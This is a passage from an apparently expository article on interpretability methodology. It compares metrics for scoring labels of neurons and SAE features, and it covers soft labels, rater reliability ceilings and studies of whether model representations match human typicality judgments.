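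Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 images out of 100,000 that show an ibex. If 10 random images also get the label "ibex", half of the labels are wrong and IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and label agree, drops only from 100% to 99.99%. SAE features are typically active on very few inputs, so a metric that barely changes when half of the labels are wrong is a poor choice for them.

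Even Pearson correlation fails if researchers choose the inputs badly. Bills and colleagues, who introduced simulation scoring, took many of their test texts from those that most activate a neuron and chose the rest at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues chose half their inputs by each method, the score dropped for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. A small random sample seldom includes the inputs with wrong extra labels, so the score behaves much like recall.

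In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, such as a classifier's output neurons, and checked whether each metric scored the correct explanations above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0, Pearson correlation had the highest average, 0.88, and cosine similarity came second at 0.87. IoU averaged 0.81 and rank correlation 0.09. However, cosine similarity's score fell below 0.05 when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model. This is a serious flaw, because adding a constant doesn't change what the neurons distinguish.

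### What a blurred boundary does to the same metrics

The sanity tests delete and add labels at random, which isn't how real raters disagree. In the furniture example, the chair would be as likely to lose its label as the lamp, and the cucumber as likely to gain one as the rug. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a more realistic version with WordNet, a database that arranges English words into broader and narrower categories. They replaced a concept with the next broader category or with its largest subcategory, and the same five metrics performed well. But every label was still a 0 or a 1, so these tests didn't measure how well the metrics handle degrees of membership.

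A simple test can show whether a metric detects the loss of gradation. Suppose a feature's activity equals the furniture vote shares, from 1 for the chair to 0 for the cucumber. Rounding its activity to 0s and 1s, with 0.5 rounding up, gives feature B, which no longer distinguishes a chair from bookends. If the vote shares are the right target, the score should drop. Pearson correlation drops from 1 to 0.85 and cosine similarity from 1 to 0.95. IoU and F1 stay at 1 if the researcher rounds the vote shares the same way. AUPRC also stays at 1, because it ranks objects by vote share but treats activity as yes or no. Three of the five metrics that passed the sanity tests therefore don't detect the rounding.

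### Scores that keep the degrees

A soft label keeps the share of votes instead of rounding it to a yes or a no. Pearson correlation can use soft labels directly, with no ties to break and no activity threshold to choose. It gives feature A a score of 0.996 and feature B a score of 0.845. A differs from the share of votes by 0.1 on the table and matches it everywhere else, while B differs by 0.3 on the lamp, 0.5 on the bookends and 0.3 on the rug.

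Pearson correlation reaches 1 only when activity rises in a straight line with the vote share. Another feature might have activities of 1, 0.99, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 on the six items. It puts them in the right order, but its correlation is only 0.88 because its activity drops steeply after the table. Nobody has shown that a network ought to respond half as strongly to bookends as to a chair, so the lower score may be unfair.

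Spearman rank correlation avoids that assumption. It replaces each value with its position in the order, gives tied values their average position, and then calculates the ordinary correlation of these ranks. Feature A and the steep feature both get 0.986 rather than 1 because they rank the chair above the table and the raters don't. Feature B gets 0.840.

Rank correlation works poorly on realistic test sets. Suppose we add 94 more vegetables that nobody calls furniture, and that A's activity is slightly different on each of the 95 vegetables, always between 0 and 0.01. These differences mean nothing, but they produce 95 separate ranks, while the votes for the vegetables are all tied. A's rank correlation falls to 0.38, while its Pearson correlation stays above 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues say rank correlation gave poor results because inputs unrelated to the neuron or the concept largely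 determine the score. Rank correlation is safer on a small set in which most items are at least arguably furniture.

Coarse ratings also cause many ties. Three raters can produce only four different vote shares. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of 100 items rated from 1 to 5, where at least 20 items must share a rank. They note that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle ties.

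Researchers who like IoU can extend it to soft labels, but the obvious way of doing so is wrong. It puts the unrounded numbers into the usual formula:

soft IoU = Σac ÷ (Σa + Σc − Σac)

For feature A this gives 2.73 ÷ 4.17, or 0.65. For B it gives 3.2 ÷ 4.3, or 0.74. Even a feature that matched the votes perfectly would get only 0.68, less than B. Wang and Blaschko (2023), in *Jaccard Metric Losses*, explain the problem using a single pixel as an example. If its soft label is 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33, but a prediction of 1 scores 0.5. For any label above 0, the best prediction is 1, so the formula rewards overconfidence.

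One of their corrections amounts to taking the smaller of the two numbers for each item, adding these up, and dividing by the sum of the larger numbers:

corrected soft IoU = Σ min(a, c) ÷ Σ max(a, c)

The corrected score equals 1 only if activity and votes match exactly. When either list contains only 0s and 1s, it gives the same result as the usual formula, so B's score doesn't change. Wang and Blaschko designed it to train networks that outline objects in images, where the outputs already lie between 0 and 1. A feature's activity isn't limited to that range, so a researcher has to rescale it first, and the choice of scale affects the score. Halving all of A's activities lowers its corrected score from 0.97 to 0.49 but leaves its correlation at 0.996.

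| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, tie counts as "yes" | 0.75 | 1 |
| IoU, tie counts as "no" | 1 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.996 | 0.845 |
| Rank correlation | 0.986 | 0.840 |
| Soft IoU, usual formula | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Soft IoU, corrected | 0.97 | 0.74 |

For most purposes, Pearson correlation with soft labels seems the best default. It passes both sanity tests, did best on neurons with known functions, and doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

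### Separate scores for clear and borderline items

A single number still doesn't show where a feature goes wrong. On the three clear items (chair, table and cucumber), the average gap between activity and vote share is 0.03 for feature A and 0 for feature B. On the three borderline items, it is 0 for A and 0.37 for B. B is slightly better at recognising clear cases but much worse on borderline ones. The average gap is more useful than a correlation here because each group has only three items, so one item could change the correlation a lot.

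Elangovan and colleagues found that splitting up the items in this way can reverse the impression given by an overall score. They studied how well language models replace human raters. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They had Claude 3 Sonnet answer each question 20 times and took its most common answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

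| Items | Agreement among people | Agreement between the model and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model does better than people only on the items that divide them and worse on the items where they all agree, although it looks as good as a person in the top row. Part of this pattern comes from the method. Agreement among people has to be 1.00 on items selected because everyone agreed, and a majority answer is less noisy than individual answers. It is more telling that the model contradicted five unanimous people on 11% of the clear items, and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset.

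The split needs more than a few raters. If 70% of people would call a lamp furniture, three raters will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the lamp will be counted among the clear items. With ten raters, this happens only about 3% of the time.

### The ceiling on any correlation

Feature A's correlation of 0.996 also takes for granted that the vote shares are exact. Ten other raters might have given the lamp 0.6 or 0.9. Let t be the share of all potential raters who would say "yes" to an item, and c the share among those whom the researcher happened to recruit. The difference between c and t is luck and has nothing to do with the feature, so in a large test set

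r(a, c) = r(a, t) × √R, where R = (variance of t) ÷ (variance of c)

R is the reliability of the votes. Since r(a, t) can't exceed 1, no feature can be expected to score above √R, however closely it follows the concept. The activations don't lower this limit further, because the network produces the same number each time it gets the same input.

A researcher can estimate R by recruiting two panels of the same size and correlating their vote shares. If the correlation is 0.64, the ceiling on a feature's score is √0.64, or 0.8. A feature that scores 0.72 against one panel has reached 90% of that ceiling, and its estimated correlation with the vote shares in the whole population is 0.72 ÷ 0.8, or 0.9.

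The ceiling can be low even if every rater is careful. If a large test set had the same mix as the six furniture items, and the table showed the whole population's vote shares, a feature that matched those shares perfectly would score about 0.74 against one vote per item, 0.88 against the average of three votes and 0.96 against the average of ten. All of the loss would come from honest disagreement about lamps, bookends and rugs.

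Rare concepts can have an even lower maximum score, because false positives easily outnumber true positives in the labels. If a sharply bounded concept applies to one image in a thousand and raters are wrong 1% of the time, a perfect detector scores only 0.30 against one rater. Averaging three raters raises this to 0.47, but a majority vote raises it to 0.88, because two raters seldom make the same random mistake. Soft labels are therefore not always better than a majority vote, which removes errors when the concept is sharply bounded, like ibex, but loses information when it is graded, like bookend.

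The formula only accounts for random error. If most raters share a misunderstanding, two panels will agree about it and the ceiling will look high. A model's ratings can also be consistent but wrong. In Elangovan and colleagues' MNLI test, Claude 3 Sonnet's repeated answers agreed with one another at 0.96, so R would be close to 1, but their agreement with the human majority was 0.72. Researchers who use a model's ratings need to measure the ceiling with human panels.

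### Explanations that predict an amount

So far the explanation has been a single label. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × pet". The predicted activity for an input x is

s(x) = w₁P(dog | x) + w₂P(pet | x) + …

where P(dog | x) is the probability that x contains a dog, and the weights w₁ and w₂ say how strongly the neuron responds to each concept. If a picture has a 50% chance of containing a dog, the dog term contributes half of its weight. Nobody has to round anything, and a single label is just an explanation with one term.

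The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, the caption-matching model. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted SigLIP's scores to resemble human yes-or-no labels. For each neuron, they then fitted weights for all the concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. That still left too many concepts to read, so they built the final explanation one concept at a time. At each step they tried the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and kept the one that improved the prediction most. They stopped at ten concepts, or earlier if adding another made little difference.

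Researchers go to this effort because strong activations are only a small part of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time. They found that the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on the classifier's performance, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

The researchers tested the explanations on images not used for fitting, with a different SigLIP model as the simulator. For ResNet-50, linear explanations reached an average correlation of 0.38 with the neurons' activity, twice the 0.19 of the best earlier method they tested. The two SigLIP models may make the same errors, but linear explanations still did better with a simulator from another model family. A stricter test replaced a neuron's real activity with the prediction and measured how much this changed the classifier's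 output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the neuron's average, linear explanations scored 0.07. The researchers suspect that many neurons have no short explanation.

Weak activity doesn't always indicate a borderline case. For example, one of these neurons, Neuron 136, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. If a researcher labelled it "snow" and assumed that its activity measured how well an input fit that label, the dogs would look like poor examples of snow. A linear explanation can include both concepts with different weights.

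The same method might also show that feature B tracks a concept other than furniture. B is a crude furniture feature, but among the six items it is active on exactly the rigid household objects. If all raters agreed on which items those are, B's correlation with "rigid household object" would be 1. A feature that responds sharply to a graded concept may therefore be tracking a different, sharper one. Six items are too few to tell, so the researcher would have to test B on other rigid objects, such as saucepans.

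A weight scales all the predicted activities by the same factor, so it can't change their relative sizes. The steep feature, with activities of 1, 0.99 and 0.2 on the chair, table and lamp, would still fit "furniture" badly unless the researcher found another concept to account for the drop from table to lamp.

### Anthropic's scale from 0 to 3

In 2024, when language models had only recently become good enough to grade such things, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried asking for a degree directly. They gave Claude 3 Opus a feature's description and a text with the activating words highlighted, and it chose one of four grades:

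- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text around them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports grades for how well about a thousand activations of each of four features, including those for the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure, matched the feature's description. Nearly all the strongest activations matched well, and the grades were lower for weaker activations.

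The scale records more than a yes or a no, but it doesn't measure degree of membership in the concept. A text can get a 1 because it is only vaguely about bridges, or because it is clearly about a bridge in the wrong place. The grades are ordered, but the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 may not be the same size. Averaging the grades, or correlating them with the feature's activity, treats the steps as equal.

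A more serious limitation is that the grader only saw texts on which the feature was active. The label "physical object" could therefore get a 3 on every text that activates feature A, just as the label "animal" has perfect recall for a neuron that responds to pets. Templeton and colleagues said they had more trouble measuring whether a feature is reliably active when its concept is present. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and found that the bridge feature was strongly active on all of them.

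They weren't too worried about poor grades for weak activations, since the strongest activations influence the model most. Oikarinen and Weng's results suggest some caution, although they concern neurons in an image classifier, not SAE features. Strongly activating images each mattered more than an average image, but there were so few that most of a neuron's total effect came from the other images.

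### What the numbers in the concept vector mean

Any of these scores will accept whatever numbers a researcher puts into the concept vector, as long as they run from 0 to 1. The same 0.5 for bookends could come from very different questions:

| Quantity | Question | What 0.5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Are bookends furniture, yes or no? | Half the raters say yes |
| Typicality rating | How good an example of furniture are they? | They are a middling example |
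| Degree of membership | To what degree are they furniture? | They partly belong |
| Model's probability | How likely is it that the label fits? | The model is undecided |

Researchers often treat typicality, degree of membership and vote shares as interchangeable. Even Hampton, who warns against using vote shares as degrees, used the share of "yes" answers as the degree of membership when he plotted the 482 items from McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment. That worked well enough for his purpose, because all three tend to rise together around the boundary. They diverge among clear members, since a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, though both are clearly birds.

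Feature A's only mismatch is of this kind. The feature is slightly less active on the table than on the chair, which is wrong according to the vote shares but may be right according to typicality ratings.

The choice makes little difference to A's score, because the cucumber and the rug dominate the correlation. It can matter much more in a test set without clear non-members. If the test set contains only birds that every rater recognises as birds, every vote share is 1. The concept vector then has a standard deviation of 0, and the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by that number. Typicality ratings would still vary, so a researcher could use them to check whether a feature is more active on robins than on penguins.

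## Do models grade category members as people do?

So far, researchers have mostly compared typical and atypical category members, such as robins and penguins, using whole sets of a model's internal numbers rather than single features. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised ratings published in the 1970s by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 language models. The models' groupings were fairly similar to the human categories, but their rankings of members within each category were mostly not similar to people's.

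### Sorting a thousand words

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer then computes a new list. Shani and colleagues collected the input embedding of every item, plus the lists from each layer when the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." They grouped the items with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to the centre of its cluster. They used as many clusters as there were human categories.

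To compare clusters with categories, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, I, is how much an item's cluster reveals about its category, in bits. Random clusters also reveal a little, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance, E:

AMI = (I − E) ÷ (H − E)

In a common version, H is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group, in whichever of the two groupings needs more bits. AMI is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. It differs from the percentage of items sorted correctly. If half of a long list were birds and half were tools, sorting 75% of them correctly would give an AMI of 0.19, and 91% would give 0.56.

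Every model beat chance, with an average AMI of about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. Size made little difference. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

For typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector u is to the vector v of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", using cosine similarity:

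cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The rank correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. It was below 0.15 for most decoder models, which predict the next token and include the models behind chatbots. The input embeddings matched the ratings better than the layers that best separated the categories did.

These scores are low even compared with a single human rater's. Barsalou's correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between two people's typicality ratings imply that one person's ratings correlate at about 0.55 to 0.77 with the average of a large group. Noise in the human data can't explain the low scores, because group averages are reliable enough for a perfect model to score about 0.95.

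### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues argue that models compress information more aggressively than people and lose nuance as a result. They score a grouping by

L = complexity + β × distortion

and set β to 1. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For K groups of equal size, this is log₂K. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. A lower L is better, and the k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

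This comparison heavily favours the clusters, because k-means reduces distortion. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, for a distortion of 0.25. If people group 0 with 4 and 1 with 5, the distortion is 4. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so L is 1.25 for the clusters and 5 for the people. But the distances come from the model, and people may see the four items differently.

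The result therefore shows that human categories aren't the most compact groups in a model's own space, but not that people compress less, because nobody measured distances in people's minds. If researchers ran k-means on human similarity judgments of the items, the clusters would probably be more compact than the human categories too. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy and "one lens among many". The typicality result doesn't depend on L, and it matters more for judging features.

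### The same test with SAE units

SAE units are meant to be easier to interpret than raw vectors, so they might also match human typicality better. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this on eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It measured the similarity of two words as the IoU of the sets of SAE units active on each. If "robin" and "bird" each activate 60 units and share 40 of them, 80 units are active on at least one of the words, so their similarity is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5.

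For category boundaries, these are the highest AMI scores in any layer, using the best SAE for each model:

| Model | Ordinary vectors | Sets of SAE units |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Correlations with human typicality ratings were scattered around zero, both for the SAE sets and for ordinary vectors. With about 30 items in a category, chance would typically move a correlation by almost 0.2 in either direction, so the score for birds or fruit alone is weak evidence, and the lack of a positive trend across dozens of categories is better. The SAE sets usually agreed much more with the model's own similarities than with people.

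The two studies disagree about input embeddings, although Bolik and colleagues call their results consistent. Bolik and colleagues found an AMI of around 0.1 for these embeddings, while Shani and colleagues reported an average of 0.45. The studies used different models and clustering algorithms, which may explain some of the gap. The exact scores depend on such choices, but both studies found a poor match with typicality.

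The SAE test also records only whether a unit is active, which is a serious limitation for studying grading. If a "bird" unit had an activity of 10 on "robin" and 3 on "penguin", that might be human-like grading, but the test would count the unit the same for both words.

### A yellow shovel

In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns. If SAE units represent separate properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the units for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences, each with one noun and up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition, and looked at which units were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the units active on the bare noun became inactive, and more became inactive with each added adjective.

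Some SAEs allow only a fixed number of active units, so any new unit has to displace another. This limit can't fully explain the losses, because SAEs without it lost units too. In a simpler test, with artificial data made from known features, SAEs kept nearly all the expected units. In real models, many of the lost units had been active in earlier layers, and most of those had an input close to zero on the noun, rather than a strongly negative one. An on-off count doesn't show whether such a unit's activity had dropped from a high level or from barely above zero.

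Bolik and colleagues interpret the losses as a mismatch with human judgment, since a yellow shovel is no less a shovel. They are right about membership, but adjectives can change typicality. A tiny, broken, golden shovel is an odd example of a shovel, and a feature that tracks human typicality judgments should be less active on it. Researchers would need typicality ratings for the phrases and the activation strength of each unit to distinguish human-like grading from instability.

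A researcher who labels a feature "shovel" after testing it on single words shouldn't assume that the label still works for longer descriptions.

### How much a cosine can miss

Comparing "robin" with the word "bird" is an indirect way to measure typicality, and one problem is that a word can have several senses. Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, explain that Renner and colleagues had used vectors that vary with context to separate senses such as orange the fruit and orange the colour. This improved the predictions of typicality considerably, to an average correlation of 0.55 on one set of English ratings.

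Another problem is that a few numbers in a vector can dominate the result. Starr, Winship and van Schijndel (2026), in *Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space*, mention research on such "rogue" dimensions. Here is an invented example with three dimensions, where the third has nothing to do with birds:

| | Vector | Cosine with "bird", first two dimensions | Cosine with "bird", all three |
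|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (2, 0, 20) | | |
| robin | (2, 0, 10) | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| penguin | (1, 1, 20) | 0.71 | 0.998 |

The robin is more similar to "bird" on the two relevant dimensions, but the third dimension puts the penguin ahead.

Researchers can avoid using the category name by measuring items along a direction chosen for the property. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) does this for ratings of properties such as size. It subtracts the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and checks where other animals fall along the difference. A line from atypical to typical birds would be a fairer test of whether a model contains information about typicality. But if researchers use human ratings to choose the line, they have to test it on other items, or the result will only reproduce the ratings they used.

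### Asking for the ratings

In the same paper, Heyman and Heyman asked an early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, for typicality ratings, using much the same instructions as for human raters. Its ratings had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the human averages. For the Dutch ratings, the average correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.37 for the best cosine measure from the pair's earlier work.

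ChatGPT's agreement with people varied widely by category. For musical instruments, it matched the Dutch group average more closely than any of the 28 human raters did, but for birds it matched less closely than any of them. Its correlation with the Dutch bird ratings was 0.19, compared with 0.43 for the older cosine measure, so asking a model directly isn't always better than using the cosine measure.

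*Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4* reports that a combined measure from GPT-4 predicted one person's ratings as well as the average rating of three to six or more other people did. GPT-4's training data may have included published ratings, so some of this accuracy could come from memorization.

Other researchers have looked at the probabilities that models give to words and sentences. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found that typicality only moderately influenced the models of the time. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used Italian sentences to test whether models find the most typical member of a category more predictable than the least typical. The models did worse on categories for which people had named more members.

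Current models also differ from people when asked to name an example of a category. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for members of categories such as fruit. With one vote per model, the top answer took 75% of the votes on average, compared with 34% for people's top answer, and the top answers matched in only 5 of 14 categories. Oranges made up 14% of people's first answers for fruit but only 3 of the models' 828 answers. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person also gave, so the models mostly chose recognisable members but from a much narrower range. The first example that comes to mind isn't necessarily the one people would rate as most typical.

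The ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the strongest reason not to conclude from cosine scores that models lack human-like typicality. Shani and colleagues needed access to internal vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-4. But a model's answers depend on many units, so we can't tell from them whether any one unit is more active for robins than for penguins.

### Three pictures at a time

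Image models show a similar gap between categories and their members. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) had people choose the odd one out of three pictures and compared their choices with the similarities between the pictures inside each model. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the human ceiling depends on how well people agree with each other.

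| Type of question | Models before fine-tuning | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Where one category ends and another begins | 82–94% for classifiers and image–text models | 89% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–58% for most models, 63% for the best | 66% |
| Pictures from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% |

People disagree more about fine distinctions, so the raw percentages understate how well the models do on them. Even after allowing for this, the models do worse on fine distinctions than on boundaries. Most models got between 39% and 75% of the way from guessing to the human ceiling on fine distinctions, while the classifiers and image–text models got at least 87% of the way on boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that has since been superseded, did about as well as the better image models or slightly better.

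Muttenthaler and colleagues then used a linear transformation to fit one model's vectors to human choices, and used the adjusted model to train the others. This raised the scores on fine distinctions to 59–63%. The original models may contain much of the relevant information but weight it differently from people, because reweighting the numbers in a vector can help this much. But the experiment measured similarity, which doesn't establish typicality, since two penguins can be very similar without either being a typical bird.

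### The missing test of a single feature

Neither Shani and colleagues nor Bolik and colleagues tested whether the strength of a single feature follows typicality, and apparently nobody else has. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) gives some reason to think it could. In that paper, a simplified network learns about objects and their properties. After training, the network places each object along an internal axis for each distinction between categories, and the paper defines an object's typicality as its position on that axis.

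The formula for an SAE unit is also very similar to the prototype model of human concepts, because both compare a weighted sum with a threshold. A unit that gave feathers, wings and flight the weights people give them would be more active on robins than on penguins. But training an SAE only rewards it for rebuilding the model's activations with few units, so a unit's weights could easily differ from people's.

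To test this, a researcher could take a feature labelled "bird", record its activity on the names of 30 birds, each placed in the same neutral sentence, and compare the results with people's typicality ratings. With only 30 items, a correlation below about 0.36 could easily be chance, so the researcher would need to test many features and categories. The names should also be equally common. People write about robins more often than cassowaries, so a feature that responds to familiar words would otherwise appear to track typicality.

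### What weak activity could mean

Suppose the "bird" feature is weakly active on some text. The text may be about a poor example of a bird, the model may have little evidence that a bird is present, or the feature may be responding to something else. Templeton and colleagues raised much the same possibilities for their Golden Gate Bridge feature. The right choice of texts could help to tell them apart:

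| What weak activity means | A text that clearly describes a penguin | A text that only hints at a robin | Other weakly activating texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer example | Weak | Strong, if the model infers a robin | Mostly atypical birds |
| Lower confidence | Strong | Weak | Mostly unclear texts |
| Different concept | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | Share another subject, such as aircraft |

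Typicality and confidence can diverge in language models, so researchers can't use either as a substitute for the other. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that models gave more typical members a higher probability in nearly all of Rosch's categories. Models trained to fill in missing words were also more certain about typical members, but models trained to predict the next word were less certain about them. The study measured outputs, so it doesn't show what weak activity in a feature means.

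Models' uncertainty may not match people's hesitation either. Before fine-tuning, the image models' uncertainty in the odd-one-out experiment was almost unrelated to how long people took to answer, except on questions about category boundaries, where the correlations were 0.21 to 0.43.

The best evidence that different levels of activity can go with different concepts comes from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They recorded neurons in four language models while the models read texts with known labels, such as news about sport, business, technology or world affairs. For each neuron, the activity on each topic roughly formed a bell curve, often with a different centre. They assigned each topic the range

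mean ± 2.5 × standard deviation

One neuron in Llama 3.2 3B is associated with technology. The most central examples of technology, texts about microchips, are in the middle of its range of technology activations. Texts at the top of the range, such as those about Wi-Fi subscription plans, mix technology with business. Texts at the bottom, such as those about genetically altered "marathon" mice, touch on sport and world affairs. Someone who read only the most strongly activating texts might label the neuron "technology business".

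These examples are only suggestive, because a language model picked out their themes after the researchers had given it the possible topics and the part of the range each text came from. The overlap between topics' ranges also varies a lot, although the abstract describes it as "minimal". For BERT on encyclopedia topics, 86% of comparisons between two topics had less than 25% overlap. For Llama on emotions, only 4% did, and 42% had more than 75% overlap.

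Haider and colleagues also tested whether the ranges are useful for changing a model's behaviour. They set many neurons to zero to make GPT-2 worse at recognising one encyclopedia topic. This cut its accuracy by 81 percentage points on that topic and by 15 on the others. Setting the neurons to zero only within that topic's range cut accuracy by 78 points on that topic and by 1.5 on the others, so the ranges separate the topics to some extent in GPT-2. They separated them less well in Llama, where accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with the ranges and by 91 without them.

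Each range need not represent a separate concept. A neuron that tracked size would have low activity on ants, medium activity on dogs and high activity on whales. Zeroing only the dog range would have little effect on the ants and whales, but "size" would still describe the neuron better than a list of animals. The neurons in this study can also have negative values, so the low end of a range isn't the same as an SAE unit that is barely active.

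### When a label names a category

A feature can match a category's boundary well and still rank its members very differently from people. Here is an invented feature:

| | Gull | Penguin | Robin | Sparrow | Chair | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The feature's correlation with being a bird is 0.90. If people rank the four birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, gull and penguin, the feature's rank correlation with typicality is −0.6. This mismatch isn't a reason to reject the label "bird", which correctly describes which of these things activate the feature. But the label misleads readers who take stronger activation to mean a better example.

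An engineer who wanted only clear cases of birds might raise the threshold to 0.8 and lose the robins and sparrows. A high threshold on a deception monitor might likewise remove some of the plainest lies and keep stranger cases. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would wrongly call the feature "seabird", although it also responds to robins and sparrows.

"Birds, especially seabirds" would be a better explanation, and researchers could test it as a weighted sum of two concepts. If no simple addition to the explanation accounts for the differences in how strongly the feature activates, the explanation should claim only that the feature is active on birds. Researchers should then score the explanation on category membership and separately report how the feature's activity varies among animals that everyone agrees are birds.

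## If a feature matches no human word, is it a jumble or a concept people lack?

Suppose researchers try every label they can think of on a feature, use careful raters, allow for borderline cases and still get low scores. The feature may respond to a jumble of unrelated things, or to a single concept that people have never formed. The scores can't be used to decide between these, because they only measure how well the feature matches labels people already have.

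### Concepts as sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat concepts and features as sets of inputs so that they can be compared exactly. The concept "dog" is the set of inputs that show dogs, and a feature is the set of inputs on which its activity is above zero. Among philosophers, Platonists think a concept exists independently of its examples, while class nominalists identify it with the set of things it applies to. Zhang and colleagues take the nominalist view because researchers already find and check feature labels by looking at examples.

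Write C for the concept's set and N for the feature's set. The paper distinguishes three ways in which a feature can match a concept, each meant to be more demanding than the last:

- Detection: N contains all of C, and possibly much else.
- Separation: N contains all of C and none of the other inputs in the data.
- Approximation: N matches C across the whole space of possible inputs, with a total error below some limit.

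The pets neuron from the earlier example detects "dog" because both dogs activate it, and it also detects "cat". It separates pets from the other animals if the monkey doesn't count as a pet. Whether it approximates "pet" also depends on inputs outside the six pictures, such as a goldfish or a stone with eyes painted on it.

Zhang and colleagues measure imperfect separation as the share of inputs that belong to one set but not the other. This equals 1 minus accuracy, so it has the same weakness as accuracy when concepts are rare. Their experiments use F1 instead.

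### Dots and rubber bands

An SAE receives each input as a list of numbers, x, which we can picture as a point. A ReLU feature is active where w · x + b is above zero, so its boundary is flat. If x had only two numbers, the boundary would be a straight line, with the feature active on one side.

Draw a red dot on the paper for every input in C and a black dot for every other input. Stretch one rubber band around all the red dots and another around all the black ones. A single feature can separate the concept if and only if the areas inside the two bands don't meet:

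Conv(C) ∩ Conv(D) = ∅

Here D is the set of other inputs, and Conv, the convex hull, is everything inside the band. (For infinite sets, the edge of the second area counts as part of it.)

If black dots surround the red ones, no single line can separate them. Several lines together can enclose the red dots, as long as no black dot lies inside the red group, as happens when the red dots form a ring with black dots in the middle. Each line corresponds to one feature, and an input is inside the enclosure when all the features are active at once. In a test with artificial data and a surrounded concept, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887.

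A feature that looks like a jumble may help to pick out an ordinary human concept when combined with other features. Alone, it is active on a mixture of things that belong to the concept and things that don't, so a researcher who studied it in isolation would find no good label.

### Tokens that start with "b"

Zhang and colleagues also tested a real language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, on concepts with sharp boundaries. A token either starts with "b" or doesn't, so the test doesn't need raters. The researchers used 168,964 tokens and 36 SAEs of different types, sizes and sparsity. In each SAE, they looked for one feature per letter, which gave 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter. For each pair, they chose the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens.

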